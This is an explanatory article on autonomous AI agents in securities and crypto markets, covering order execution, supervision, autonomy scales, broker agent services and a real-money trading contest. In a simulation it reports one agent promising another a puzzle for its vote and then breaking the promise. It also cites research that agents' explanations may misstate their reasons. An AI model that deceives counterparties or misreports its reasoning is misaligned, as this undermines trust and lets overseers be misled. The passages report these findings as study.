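# Autonomous AI agents in markets: what autonomy means for economic oversight

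## How markets work and who supervises them

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that takes a series of actions towards a goal using tools such as data feeds, trading accounts or payment accounts. In markets, people and firms use agents to trade securities, buy goods and make payments. The person or firm an agent acts for is its principal, and the goal, permissions and limits the principal gives it are its mandate. An agent's autonomy is how much it decides and does without a person choosing or approving the step. Supervisors are the public authorities that oversee firms or markets, such as securities regulators and central banks. They wrote most of their rules for automated trading when trading programs typically followed instructions a person had spelled out.

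### From a decision to a trade

When an investor presses "sell" in an online account, the order goes to a broker rather than directly to the market, and the broker decides where to send it. *Trade Execution* (2013), an investor guide from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, lists the main options: an exchange, an electronic network that matches buyers with sellers, a dealer, or another division of the broker's own firm. Some dealers and exchanges pay brokers for sending them orders, which gives a broker a reason to prefer a venue that may not suit the customer. This conflict of interest arose long before anyone delegated a trade to software. Brokers also have a duty of best execution, which requires them to seek the best terms reasonably available, taking into account the chance of a better price, the speed of the trade and the likelihood that it will happen at all. The sums are small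 for one person (five cents a share on 500 shares is $25).

On most exchanges, the order then goes to an order book, the list of all offers to buy and sell that are waiting for a match. Gould, Porter and colleagues reported in *Limit order books* (2010) that more than half of the world's financial markets used this mechanism. A trader can submit a limit order, which sets the worst price the trader will accept and waits in the book if nobody will trade at that price. A market order trades immediately at the best prices available. The bid is the highest price any waiting buyer offers, the ask is the lowest price any waiting seller will accept, and the spread is the gap between them. Traders often take the midpoint as the current price. When several orders wait at the same price, the earliest usually trades first.

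In an example from Gould and colleagues, an investor sells more shares than buyers want at the best price. The bid is $1.50 and the ask is $1.53. If one lot is 100 shares, buyers want 200 shares at $1.50, another 100 at $1.49, and more at $1.48. A market order to sell 400 shares therefore sells 200 at $1.50, 100 at $1.49, and the last 100 at $1.48.

| Price | Shares sold | Proceeds |
|---|---|---|
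| $1.50 | 200 | $300 |
| $1.49 | 100 | $149 |
| $1.48 | 100 | $148 |
| Total | 400 | $597 |

At the quoted bid of $1.50, 400 shares would sell for $600. The seller receives $597 because the order uses up the bids at the best price and the remaining shares sell at lower prices. The sale also lowers the bid to $1.48, widens the spread from three cents to five, and lowers the midpoint from $1.515 to $1.505, although nobody has learned anything new about the company.

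The investor could have set a limit of $1.50 instead. Half the shares would then have sold at once, and the other half would have stayed in the order book at $1.50, perhaps never selling. The SEC's *Understanding Order Types* warns that a limit order protects the price but may never trade. Any trader with a deadline, human or software, has to choose between risking a worse price and risking no trade.

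### Liquidity, market makers and price impact

A market is liquid when people can trade in it quickly without moving the price much. Gould and colleagues, following the economist Albert Kyle, divide liquidity into three properties: tightness (how little it costs to buy and quickly resell), depth (how large an order the market absorbs before the price moves by a given amount) and resiliency (how fast the price recovers after a trade that carried no information). The visible order book is an imperfect guide to all three because some traders hide the size of their orders, some reveal their intentions only when they trade, and many cancel orders almost immediately after placing them.

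Much of the liquidity comes from market makers, firms that stand ready both to buy and to sell and earn the spread in return. Their two main risks are being left with an asset that falls in value and trading with somebody who knows more than they do. A market maker that sees either risk growing can widen its spread or stop quoting, which is why liquidity can disappear just when many people want to sell, as it did in the US flash crash of May 2010. Market making is also one of the most automated activities in finance. By the late 2000s, high-frequency trading firms, which use very fast computers to place and cancel orders, had taken it over on most venues (Aldridge, 2026, *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*).

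Price impact is how far an order moves the price against the trader who places it. Large investors try to limit it by splitting a big order into many small ones and letting the book refill in between. Even so, impact follows a fairly regular pattern. An unusually complete measurement comes from Sato and Kanazawa's *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (2024). They had records of every trading account for all liquid stocks on the Tokyo Stock Exchange over eight years, and they treated each run of market orders in the same direction from one trader as a single large order. On average, the price moved as follows:

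price move ≈ *c* × daily volatility × √(order size ÷ daily trading volume)

Daily volatility is the size of a typical day's price movement, and *c* is a constant that differs from stock to stock and averages 0.84. The measured exponent averaged 0.489 across 2,299 stock records, compared with 0.5 for an exact square root. Judging by a simulation, limited sample size explained nearly all the scatter. If a share has an average *c* and typically moves 2% in a day, an order for 1% of the day's volume would shift its price by about 0.17%, and an order four times as large would shift it by about 0.34%.

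The first part of an order therefore moves the price most per share. According to *The "double" square-root law* (2025), average impact depends mainly on the total volume traded and hardly on the schedule, if the order is not too large a share of trading at the time. Clever timing therefore seems to help little. A single order in a thin market can move the price far more than the average. But even the average impact means that an agent with a sizeable account changes the prices everyone else sees, whatever its principal intended.

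### Three generations of automated trader

Professional trading without algorithms is now the exception, according to the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA). ESMA defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer determines at least one feature of an order other than where to send it, such as its timing, price or quantity. This definition covers programs that work in very different ways.

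In the oldest kind of trading program, people write the rules. A simple program might sell 1,000 shares every five minutes until it has sold 50,000, and a more elaborate one might trade faster when the market is busy. Coding errors or interactions between programs can still make things go badly wrong, but someone who reads the code can in principle work out what the program will do in a given situation. Colliard et al. (2025) note that securities trading algorithms were of this kind until recently.

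Reinforcement learning replaces written rules with trial and error, making actions that earn more reward more likely. Royal Bank of Canada launched a trading system of this type, Aiden, in October 2020 (Markets Media, *RBC Capital Markets Launches AI-powered Trading Platform*, 2020). A customer tells the bank what to buy or sell and by when, and Aiden works through the order. According to RBC Borealis, the bank's AI research arm, the system takes in several hundred measurements of the market and of its own progress, then picks a level of aggressiveness, from doing nothing to trading immediately at the other side's price. Separate software turns that choice into an order. Aiden's reward depends on how its prices compare with the market's volume-weighted average price over the period. It learned in a simulated market based on historical data, because mistakes made while learning in the real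 market would lose money. It also draws each action at random from a set of learned probabilities, so the same market conditions can lead to different orders.

Exchanges have adopted the method too. In September 2023 the SEC approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning to adjust a waiting time, previously ten milliseconds, according to The Star's *Nasdaq gets SEC nod for first exchange AI-driven order type* (2023). Both systems are real deployments, but people kept their range of choices narrow, and neither decides what to invest in.

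Much of the research on learning traders uses Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that Chris Watkins introduced in a doctoral thesis, according to Royal Holloway, Watkins's university. The program keeps a table that estimates the payoff from each possible action in each situation. After each step it blends the old estimate with what has just happened: new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (reward + γ × best value in the next situation). The learning rate α sets how much weight the latest experience gets, and γ sets how much later rewards count. If an entry stands at 10, the latest experience points to 20 and α is 0.1, the entry rises to 11. The program usually takes the action with the highest entry (exploitation) but occasionally tries another (exploration). In a stable environment, the table provably settles on the correct values if the program keeps trying every action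 in every situation endlessly and the learning rate shrinks suitably over time. A market full of other learning programs is not stable, because each program's best action shifts as the others learn. According to slides on the website of the European Central Bank (ECB), economists study such systems through simulation because they are hard to analyse theoretically and data on real ones are scarce. Commercial systems may differ a good deal from the simulated ones. Aiden, for instance, has no table of values and uses a neural network that outputs probabilities for its actions.

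The newest generation of agents is built on large language models (LLMs), which are AI models trained on text that can reason, write and call tools. Aldridge describes LLM agents that find goods and services, negotiate terms and pay, with little or no human involvement. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) explain that reinforcement-learning systems, the previous generation, act on the payoffs they have experienced, while LLMs reason from the context in their prompts and from patterns learned in training. A principal can therefore give an LLM agent a task in ordinary language, even one it was not specifically trained to do. LLM agents are also less predictable. In a simulation by Anand and colleagues, identical LLM investors with identical instructions formed different beliefs about what the others would do.

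One trade can involve all of these generations. An LLM agent might choose a share and pass the order to a broker whose older software splits it up. Under ESMA's reading of EU law, the rules apply if a computer has set the price or quantity, even if a person approves each order. They do not apply to a program that only suggests an opportunity to a human trader, provided that the trader's order does not then go through an algorithm.

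### What supervisors protect

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) sets the global standards for securities regulation (Bank for International Settlements, *IOSCO Principles*, 2023). Its *Objectives and Principles of Securities Regulation* (2017) lists three aims: to protect investors; to keep markets fair, efficient and transparent; and to reduce systemic risk, the danger that trouble in one place spreads through the financial system. National regulators put these aims into practice. Other authorities oversee competition and payments.

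| Aim | Main authority | What it does | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair dealing | Securities regulator | Authorises brokers and exchanges; pursues fraud and manipulation | SEC; the Netherlands' AFM |
| Competition | Competition authority | Acts against cartels and abuse of market power | European Commission; US Department of Justice |
| Financial stability | Central bank, with bank supervisors | Watches for losses and forced sales that could spread; lends in a crisis | Federal Reserve; ECB |
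| Safe payments | Central bank for payment systems; financial regulator for payment firms | Checks that payments are reliable and that firms safeguard customers' money | ECB; the UK's Financial Conduct Authority |

In practice, these responsibilities overlap. IOSCO expects securities regulators to help manage systemic risk as well, and exchanges police their own members under a regulator's supervision. An agent with both a trading account and a payment account could fall under several authorities, each of which sees only part of what it does. The company that built the agent may be neither a broker nor an exchange, so it may not answer directly to any of them. Under IOSCO's principles, however, regulators should regularly review where the boundary of regulation lies.

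### How supervisors have overseen automated trading

Supervisors of automated trading have relied on testing before use, limits on orders, record-keeping, and a firm that is responsible for the result, rather than trying to judge each trade. The EU's rules are a detailed example, and ESMA's briefing explains them without adding to them.

A firm must test an algorithm before using it and again after any material change. ESMA suggests that firms treat retraining a machine-learning component as a possible reason to test again. The firm's systems must also handle twice the highest volume of the previous six months. Once the algorithm is running, automatic checks called pre-trade controls stop orders that breach set limits from reaching the market. The firm must document its tests and approve, time-stamp and record each material change. When trading becomes disorderly, these records help a supervisor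 link the behaviour to one of the many strategies the firm may be running.

An investment firm remains responsible for its algorithm even when someone else supplied it. ESMA expects such a firm to understand the software well enough to oversee it, and to be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent.

Neither the main EU law on securities trading, known as MiFID II, nor its technical standard on algorithmic trading mentions AI specifically. ESMA, the EU's securities markets regulator, still applies the existing duties to firms that use it. A firm should be able to explain how AI affects its algorithms' decisions, and it should watch for small adjustments that add up to a material change that has not been tested. Both duties are easier to meet for a program with written rules than for one that keeps learning or an agent that chooses its own steps.

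## What it means for an agent to act autonomously in a market

Autonomy in a market has several parts, and a principal can set most of them separately. Aiden, Royal Bank of Canada's trading system, chooses how aggressively to trade without human approval, but it doesn't decide what to buy or by when. An LLM agent might design a whole portfolio but need a person to approve every order. Neither system is simply more autonomous than the other, because each makes decisions that the other can't make alone.

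### The dimensions of autonomy

A principal can give an agent a precise goal (sell 50,000 shares by four o'clock) or a vague one (make the fund grow). The vaguer the goal, the more the agent has to fill in. Whatever the goal, a person may fix the steps or leave them to the agent. In either case, a person may approve every order, only large ones, or none.

The money and tools an agent controls determine how much damage an unapproved action can do. The longer it runs unattended, the more such actions it can take before anyone checks. An agent may also change while in use, through further training or a memory that carries notes between sessions.

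Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. In their example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator can run all day without supervision, while an agent with many powerful tools may stop to consult its user at every turn. A firm can therefore buy the most capable model available and still require it to ask for approval before it acts.

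Users do not always keep the requirement that they approve an agent's actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which by default asks for approval of each action. New users turned approval off entirely in about 20% of sessions, and users with experience of around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users, so they had partly replaced approving each action with watching the agent and interrupting it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. These users were mostly writing software, and a software mistake is often easier to undo than a trade.

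### Published scales

Feng and colleagues define an agent's level of autonomy by what the user still has to do. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) adapt the scale used for self-driving cars and ask how many tasks the system can perform without its principal.

| Level | Feng and colleagues: the user's role | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: what the system does alone |
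|---|---|---|
| 0 | (no such level) | Nothing; it acts only as the principal dictates |
| 1 | Operator: plans and directs, with help on request | One task |
| 2 | Collaborator: shares the work and can take over | A range of tasks, with the principal ready to take control |
| 3 | Consultant: gives feedback while the agent leads | Most tasks, with the principal's input on critical decisions |
| 4 | Approver: signs off consequential actions and removes obstacles | All tasks in certain circumstances |
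| 5 | Observer: can watch, and can switch the agent off | All tasks, without oversight or control |

Level numbers on the two scales are not equivalent. A trading agent that plans everything but needs a signature on each order is at level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale but fits level 3 on the other, because it still depends on its principal for the critical decision. The labels can also mislead, since *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also describes an older scale, based on the agent's role, in which "consultant" means the AI and not the user.

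A single number also leaves out money and tools. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore grade three other properties: efficacy (how much the agent can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. They give the same autonomy grade to AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, but they give Claude a much higher efficacy grade. They also compare an AI financial adviser that only recommends trades with one that executes them, for millions of dollars, and these two also differ in efficacy. But the efficacy grades fit markets awkwardly. They distinguish simulated environments, environments the agent can affect only through people, and physical ones, whereas an agent that sends orders straight to an exchange acts directly on the world without touching anything physical.

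The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokerage firms, defines agents without using levels. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert's article for FINRA, describes them as programs that complete tasks "autonomously, without human intervention". Taken literally, this definition excludes an agent that waits for approval, yet the article's list of agents includes trade execution agents with "varying levels of human oversight". FINRA's 2027 oversight report has more flexible wording. According to Almazora's *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (2026), it warns about agents that complete tasks "with minimal or no human validation", which emphasizes whether anyone checks the work.

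### From a goal to an order

Suppose a manager gives an agent a $10 million fund and the mandate "grow this fund, never lose more than 5% in a month". *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) divides the path from such a goal to a trading order into four layers.

The data perception layer collects prices, company filings, news and the fund's own positions, aligns their time stamps and records where each item came from. In the reasoning layer, an LLM interprets the text, statistical models forecast returns and risks, and an optimiser works out which portfolios are feasible. The strategy layer then produces what Gong calls a decision object, a proposed action together with its constraints and reasons. It might be a proposal to buy $200,000 of one company's shares at no more than $40 each, with an estimate of how much the purchase would add to the fund's risk. The proposal does not reach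 the market until the execution and control layer has checked it against the fund's limits, obtained any approval it needs and sent the order. Once the order fills, the data perception layer collects the new position and price, and the process repeats.

Gong writes the last step as *q* = Λ(*D*; *A*, *S*), where *D* is the decision object, *q* is the action that reaches the market, and Λ stands for the approval rules, limits and checks between them. *A* is autonomy depth, from 0 to 1, and *S* is how well the firm or a regulator can reconstruct the agent's decisions and intervene. Two agents with the same *D* can therefore trade at very different speeds and sizes. Gong uses the equation to organise the problem and does not calibrate it to real agents. In the equation, approval affects how *D* becomes *q*, after the agent has done most of its thinking.

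### One mandate, three degrees of autonomy

Someone has to decide what the mandate means before trading begins, including whether the 5% limit applies to losses over the calendar month or from the fund's peak. If the fund rises from $10 million to $10.6 million in the middle of a month and ends it back at $10 million, it has lost nothing over the month but 5.7% from its peak. The word "never" is even harder to interpret, because no fund that holds shares can promise never to exceed the limit. If the fund's monthly returns follow a bell curve with an average of 0.5% and a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of 4%, it will lose more than 5% in about one month in 12. Moving half the money into cash that earns nothing cuts this to about one month in 230 but also halves the expected growth, and the mandate doesn't specify which option is right.

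The manager can use the agent as an adviser, let it prepare orders for approval, or let it trade without approval.

| Decision | Adviser | Agent that needs approval | Agent that needs none |
|---|---|---|---|
| What "5% in a month" means | Manager | Agent, unless the manager spells it out | Agent, unless the manager spells it out |
| How much risk to take for growth | Manager | Agent, within what the manager will sign | Agent |
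| Which investments to propose | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Size and price of each order | Manager | Agent proposes, manager accepts or refuses | Agent |
| Whether an order goes out | Manager | Manager | Agent, within preset limits |
| What to do close to the 5% limit | Manager | Agent proposes, manager accepts or refuses | Agent |
| When to switch the agent off | Manager | Manager | Manager |

Much of the judgement moves to the agent between the first and second columns, before it can trade. A manager who signs forty sensible-looking orders may never learn that the agent measures losses by calendar month. Feng and colleagues also warn that approvers who lose interest start approving without checking.

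The last step, removing the need for approval, mainly changes speed. Suppose the fund has fallen to $9.52 million, so that a further drop of about 0.2% would breach the limit. The adviser recommends selling, but the manager may decide that the fall is a blip. The agent that needs approval prepares sell orders, but can't place them while the manager is at lunch. The agent that needs no approval can sell within seconds, but its selling pushes prices down, and it may sell just before they recover. Gong expects firms to settle for now on "bounded autonomy", in which agents act within preset limits and people handle the exceptions. This forecast leaves open how wide the limits will be.

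### Three assumptions that LLM agents break

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies three assumptions behind both trading firms' testing and record-keeping duties and US guidance on model risk, and argues that LLM agents violate all three.

One assumption in economic oversight is that the logic behind a decision is written down and a reviewer can inspect it. An LLM agent instead provides a written explanation, which may misstate why it acted or which inputs mattered.

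Existing oversight also treats the firm's book, the record of positions that the firm reconciles every day, as the whole of the system's state. But an LLM agent may also carry beliefs from one session to the next. If the fund's agent reads a false report about a company and stores the note "outlook positive", the note keeps influencing its purchases for weeks, even though the book is correct and no risk limit is breached.

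Finally, supervisors assume that a validated version will respond the same way to the same inputs until the firm makes a controlled change. LLM agents do not reliably do this. The vendor of a hosted model can also update it, so the model now trading may not be the one the firm tested. A duty to retest after a material change has limited effect if the firm does not know about the change.

Aiden already did not fully fit two of these assumptions, since its logic sits in a neural network and it draws its actions at random. But it chooses from a short list of actions, which makes it far easier to test than an agent that can research any company and write its own plan. A firm could recover some of the old certainty by fixing the model version and clearing the agent's memory every night, but the agent would then lose its record of why it bought shares the day before. US bank regulators replaced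 their model-risk guidance in April 2026, and according to Ren and colleagues, the new version does not cover generative and agentic AI.

### Do such agents have goals?

The fund's agent had to choose between investing the whole fund and holding half of it in cash. If it made such choices consistently, an economist could say that it had a goal without claiming that it wanted anything. In economics, a chooser has a utility function if one way of scoring outcomes reproduces all its choices.

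Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, reject treating AI agents as standard economic agents, but first present the arguments for doing so. Developers build these systems to maximise an objective, which is also how economists model people. Several experiments found LLM choices consistent with expected utility, meaning that the models chose as if weighing each outcome's value by its probability. LLMs' training data also includes economics textbooks, and where their choices depart from the theory, they sometimes make the same errors as people. If all this held, economists could apply their existing models to AI agents.

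Hadfield and Koh object that the evidence is thin, particularly on whether the models have stable preferences and beliefs, and that results for one generation may not hold for the next. Small differences between agents and people can also grow when many of them interact. Their deepest objection is that an agent may optimise very well for something nobody intended, because a designer cannot write a reward that covers every situation, just as an employer cannot write a contract that covers every contingency. They also cite weak scores on economic reasoning, including a top model of 2024 that did only 33% better than guessing. Models have improved so much since then that this point is now weak, but better reasoning does not resolve their other objections.

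Buchanan and Foster (2026) tested the question more directly in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. They had twelve models choose between assets described only by expected return and standard deviation, such as 5% with a standard deviation of 10% and 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. A common textbook formula scores each asset as return − ½ × *a* × (standard deviation)², where *a* measures dislike of risk. A chooser following this formula would take the riskier asset here only if *a* were below about 4.7. Every model was risk averse, but the degree varied between AI companies, so a manager who changes supplier may get a different portfolio from the same instruction.

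The models' rankings were largely consistent. The models almost never preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, a pattern that would let another trader drain their money through repeated swaps. But reordering the options, or adding a third asset that was plainly worse, changed how strongly they preferred one option to another, which can change the choice when the options are close. Buchanan and Foster also trained one open model to match chosen levels of risk tolerance with high precision. Because they required one-word answers, their results describe a model's default leaning, not what an agent would choose after long research under a detailed mandate.

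An agent with consistent preferences may not work harder to satisfy them, either. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) inferred seven models' preferences from repeated choices between pairs of outcomes, and their estimates correctly predicted 94% of further choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Judges who did not know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for a favoured outcome 51% of the time, no better than chance. When the researchers instead stressed that good work mattered, the judges preferred the result 77% of the time. A principal should therefore expect more from clear instructions than from offering an agent something it appears to like.

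Agents may also judge their principals' preferences inconsistently. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested models' judgements of how much a person would pay for various items. The difference between the prices for two items should equal the payment that would make the person indifferent to swapping them, but no single utility function could reproduce the models' answers.

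These results support using economic models to describe how a given agent makes a narrow kind of choice. They give much less reason to assume that the description will still hold with a new prompt or model version. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly treats such tests as diagnostics of a trained system, not as proof of a stable utility function. Tests of individual agents are also not enough to predict how a market of them will behave. In the simulated markets of *Machine Spirits* (2026), agents that all used the same frontier model behaved much as standard theory predicts, while some mixed groups produced price bubbles.

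### Economic behaviour without economic instructions

Most of these experiments give the model an economic problem to solve. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, instead tested whether agents would begin to trade, lend and bargain without being told to. They built small simulated worlds, each with six identical agents running on GPT or DeepSeek models. Every agent started with 38 units of energy, lost 3 a day plus 0.08 for each call to its model, and dropped out permanently at zero. Agents could send messages, vote, run for office and give each other energy. Twenty-four of the worlds, which ran for up to 25 days, also had three cybersecurity puzzles a day. An agent that solved a puzzle assigned to it received 14, 22 or 34 units, depending on the puzzle.

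In a single trial world without puzzles, the agents talked and chose leaders but never gave each other anything. In the 12 worlds of the main experiment, which had puzzles, they made 86 transfers, averaging about 1.6 units. Of these, 34 went to agents that could not pay the next day's charge, and 30 of the recipients survived it. Agents also made loans and traded votes for access to puzzles. One candidate promised another agent a puzzle in return for its vote. After winning, it gave all three puzzles to others, and it later admitted breaking the promise.

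The main experiment varied the power of the elected leader. In half the worlds the leader assigned the puzzles, and in the other half the system assigned them at random after the same kind of election. Letting the leader assign puzzles raised a measure of inequality by 0.085 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also reduced the number of days on which puzzles went unassigned and shortened the spells in which any one agent got none. The estimate is rough because there were only six worlds on each side, but the effect was in the same direction for both model families.

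Zhang and Shang then changed the wording and the rules separately. Deleting the instruction to survive had little effect on how often agents rescued each other. When running out of energy no longer had any consequence, transfers fell from 41 to 1 across four matched worlds, but agents kept competing for office and promising each other puzzles.

The agents' models had already learned about such practices from human writing full of loans, elections and broken promises, and the researchers had supplied the means to vote and to transfer energy. The results still matter for how a principal writes a mandate, because the agents' dealings depended more on what they could control, and what happened when they ran out of it, than on the wording of their instructions. The agents also struck bargains that nobody had asked for.

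## What agents do in finance and commerce today

Outside simulations, people and firms have been slower to give agents control over money. Banks and asset managers use agents widely, but mostly for work where the agents don't place orders. Among the deployments companies have described publicly, the agents with the most freedom to trade are those that individuals connect to their own brokerage accounts.

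### Banks and asset managers

Financial firms already use agents to detect fraud, serve customers and do back-office work, according to Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*. Banking Dive reports that BNY, a large US bank, is deploying hundreds of "digital employees", while TD Bank's US business is still assessing what agents could do for it. Quantitative traders use LLMs to read the news, and hedge funds use them to draft memos. But firms still want a person involved when real money is at stake, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026).

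An agent that investigates fraud alerts might run all night without approval, yet be unable to place an order. Its owner could still truthfully say in a survey that the firm uses autonomous agents.

In a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, at the University of Cambridge, 52% of financial-sector respondents reported active adoption of agentic AI, according to Reuters. Of all respondents, 29% were running pilots and 23% were "scaling or transforming" their use, so fewer than half of the adopters had moved beyond a pilot. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, reported in June 2026 that 62% of financial services firms had deployed AI agents and that 93% of those firms gave the agents autonomy, according to Banking Dive. About 58% of all the firms therefore had agents with some autonomy, which could mean anything from choosing which document to read next to sending a payment.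 Neither Reuters nor Banking Dive gives the number of respondents, and the two surveys asked about different things, so the gap between 52% and 62% does not show that adoption grew.

Neither result shows how many firms let an agent trade without approval. A survey would have to ask whether any agent can send orders, who approves orders and how large they can be. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise scepticism about claims of adoption because agentic AI has no clear definition and its financial return is hard to gauge. Controls may also lag behind use. In a Deloitte survey published in April, only 21% of IT and business leaders believed their organisations had a mature governance model for agentic AI, according to Wealth Professional's *AI agents can now trade your stocks*.

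More specific evidence suggests that unapproved trading by firms is rare. The Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body, reviewed how practitioners use AI in markets. In the speech *Agents of change*, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) cites that review as evidence that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks, such as research. Breeden also warns that this pattern could change quickly.

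Traders expect slower change. St. Clair (2026) reports in the trade publication Risk.net that in November 2026 they called agentic traders "a long way off", pointing to the danger of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Traders know the work well, but they also have an interest in believing that software cannot do it.

The asset manager Intelligent Alpha has a fund driven by LLMs, though its head, Doug Clinton, told ThinkAdvisor that the models have "personalities that you have to manage almost like a human analyst". He said results can improve when someone tells a model it is showing a bias.

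### Brokers that let customers connect an agent

Many brokers now let customers connect an AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, to a trading account. Most of these connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic launched in 2024 for linking AI applications to outside services. The broker runs a server that offers a defined set of tools, such as tools for checking a balance or preparing an order. Once the customer logs in through the broker's own page and authorises the connection, the assistant can use these tools. The customer can therefore choose how much autonomy to give the assistant, within the limits the broker sets.

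Scalable Capital, a Munich-based bank and broker, opened its platform to AI assistants in August 2026 (Fortune, 2026). The assistant can analyse a portfolio and propose trades, but the customer must approve each order in Scalable's app, and agents never handle payments (Scalable Capital, *Agentic Investing*). Savings plans need the same explicit confirmation (PYMNTS, *Retail Investing Opens Up to AI Assistants*). The trading platform Capital.com also requires a preview and a confirmation for every order (Financial IT, 2026).

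Interactive Brokers, a large US broker, began with a similar rule. On 1 June 2026 it announced a connection to Claude with the promise "The Client Approves Every Trade" (Interactive Brokers, 2026). On 28 July it extended access to nearly any AI tool that supports MCP (Interactive Brokers, 2026). It has since introduced Autonomous Trading, in which an agent places orders without the customer confirming each one. *AI That Understands Your Portfolio* describes the feature as new and planned for eligible clients of Interactive Brokers' US, UK, Australian and Singaporean companies.

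To qualify for Interactive Brokers' Autonomous Trading, a customer must first approve at least ten AI-prepared trades of $100 or more over two weeks. The agent then trades from a separate partition of the account that holds only the cash the customer moves there. It can trade eligible stocks and stock options, but it cannot borrow, sell short or buy penny stocks, and the broker slows the rate at which the agent submits orders. Ten trades may teach the customer how the connection works, but they are too few to show how the agent behaves when markets fall.

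The partition also does not cover every way of using an agent. Interactive Brokers warns that customers who link an AI provider, "including browser-based and similar agents", give it full control of the account without limits. The warning seems to be about agents that operate the ordinary website as a person would, which would bypass the partition.

Robinhood, a US broker popular with individual investors, announced its Agentic Trading service in May 2026. From the start, the service let outside agents trade shares without the customer's approval of each transaction, Wealth Professional's *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading* reports. The agent can use only the money in a dedicated account. Robinhood later added options and cryptocurrency, and agents can trade cryptocurrency around the clock, according to Crowdfund Insider's *A New Era of Trading*. The company told customers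 that agents can misread instructions, act on stale data and lose the whole deposit. It does not supervise or audit the agents, Pulse 2.0's *Robinhood Launches Agentic Trading And AI Credit Card* reports.

Coinbase, a US cryptocurrency exchange, followed in June with Coinbase for Agents, which lets an agent trade cryptocurrencies and derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on another asset's price. In an example from Coinbase, a customer asks an agent to buy $20 of the cryptocurrency ether every day for two weeks, at the time of day when it has usually been cheapest. The agent studies 30 days of hourly prices, picks the time and schedules the purchases. A customer can confine the agent to a separate portfolio or give it the main account. The separate portfolio was the main safeguard against a large mistake at launch, because limits on trade size and spending were not yet available,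 though Coinbase promised them "soon".

| Service | What the agent may trade | Approval of each order | Money within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalable Capital | Securities and savings plans | Required | The account, but no deposits or withdrawals |
| Interactive Brokers, standard connection | Nothing alone; it prepares orders | Required | None without approval |
| Interactive Brokers, Autonomous Trading | Eligible stocks and stock options | Not required | Cash moved into a partition |
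| Robinhood Agentic Trading | Shares, options and cryptocurrency | Not required | Cash deposited in a separate account |
| Coinbase for Agents | Cryptocurrency and derivatives | Not required | A separate portfolio or the main account |

On Feng and colleagues' scale, a Scalable customer who lets the agent plan everything is an approver (level 4), and a Robinhood customer who does the same is an observer (level 5). Either customer could instead ask the agent to buy ten shares of a named company, which leaves it almost nothing to decide. Interactive Brokers' examples of autonomous trading also vary in how much they leave the agent to decide. "Close any stock position that falls 15% below my cost basis" is a rule that a much older program could follow. An instruction to manage a list of the top ten AI-themed stocks, refreshed weekly, requires the agent to judge which companies belong on it.

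The companies have published little about how much money agents control. Coinbase, Interactive Brokers and Scalable give no figures on their product pages for that money or the returns agents earn. The Next Web's *Scalable Capital connects €60bn of client assets to outside AI assistants* reports that Scalable has more than a million clients and over €60 billion under management, but those figures cover the whole firm, including customers who have never connected an assistant. A Robinhood executive told ThinkAdvisor (2026) that some people were testing hypotheses and others were rebalancing their portfolios. Supervisors may find these agents hard to see because the model runs outside the broker.

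### Contests with real money

Agents in public trading contests get a vaguer goal than those in most brokers' examples, and the organisers publish the results. The best known contest is Alpha Arena, run by Nof1, a US start-up. In its first season, six models each traded $10,000 of real money without human intervention for 17 days from 18 October 2025. They traded perpetual futures, which are contracts with no expiry date that track the price of a cryptocurrency. All six received the same instructions and market data, but no news, and could borrow to hold positions worth up to 20 times their own money. At that limit, a 5% price move against a position wipes out the trader's stake.

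Only two models made a profit. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances that Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, shared:

| Model | Final balance | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

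Together the models lost about 30% of the $60,000. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) gives the same returns for the two winners but different losses for the other four, including 31% for Claude. The models also traded differently. Qwen traded only 43 times and often held no position, while Gemini traded 238 times and paid fees on every trade. Claude almost never bet on a price falling.

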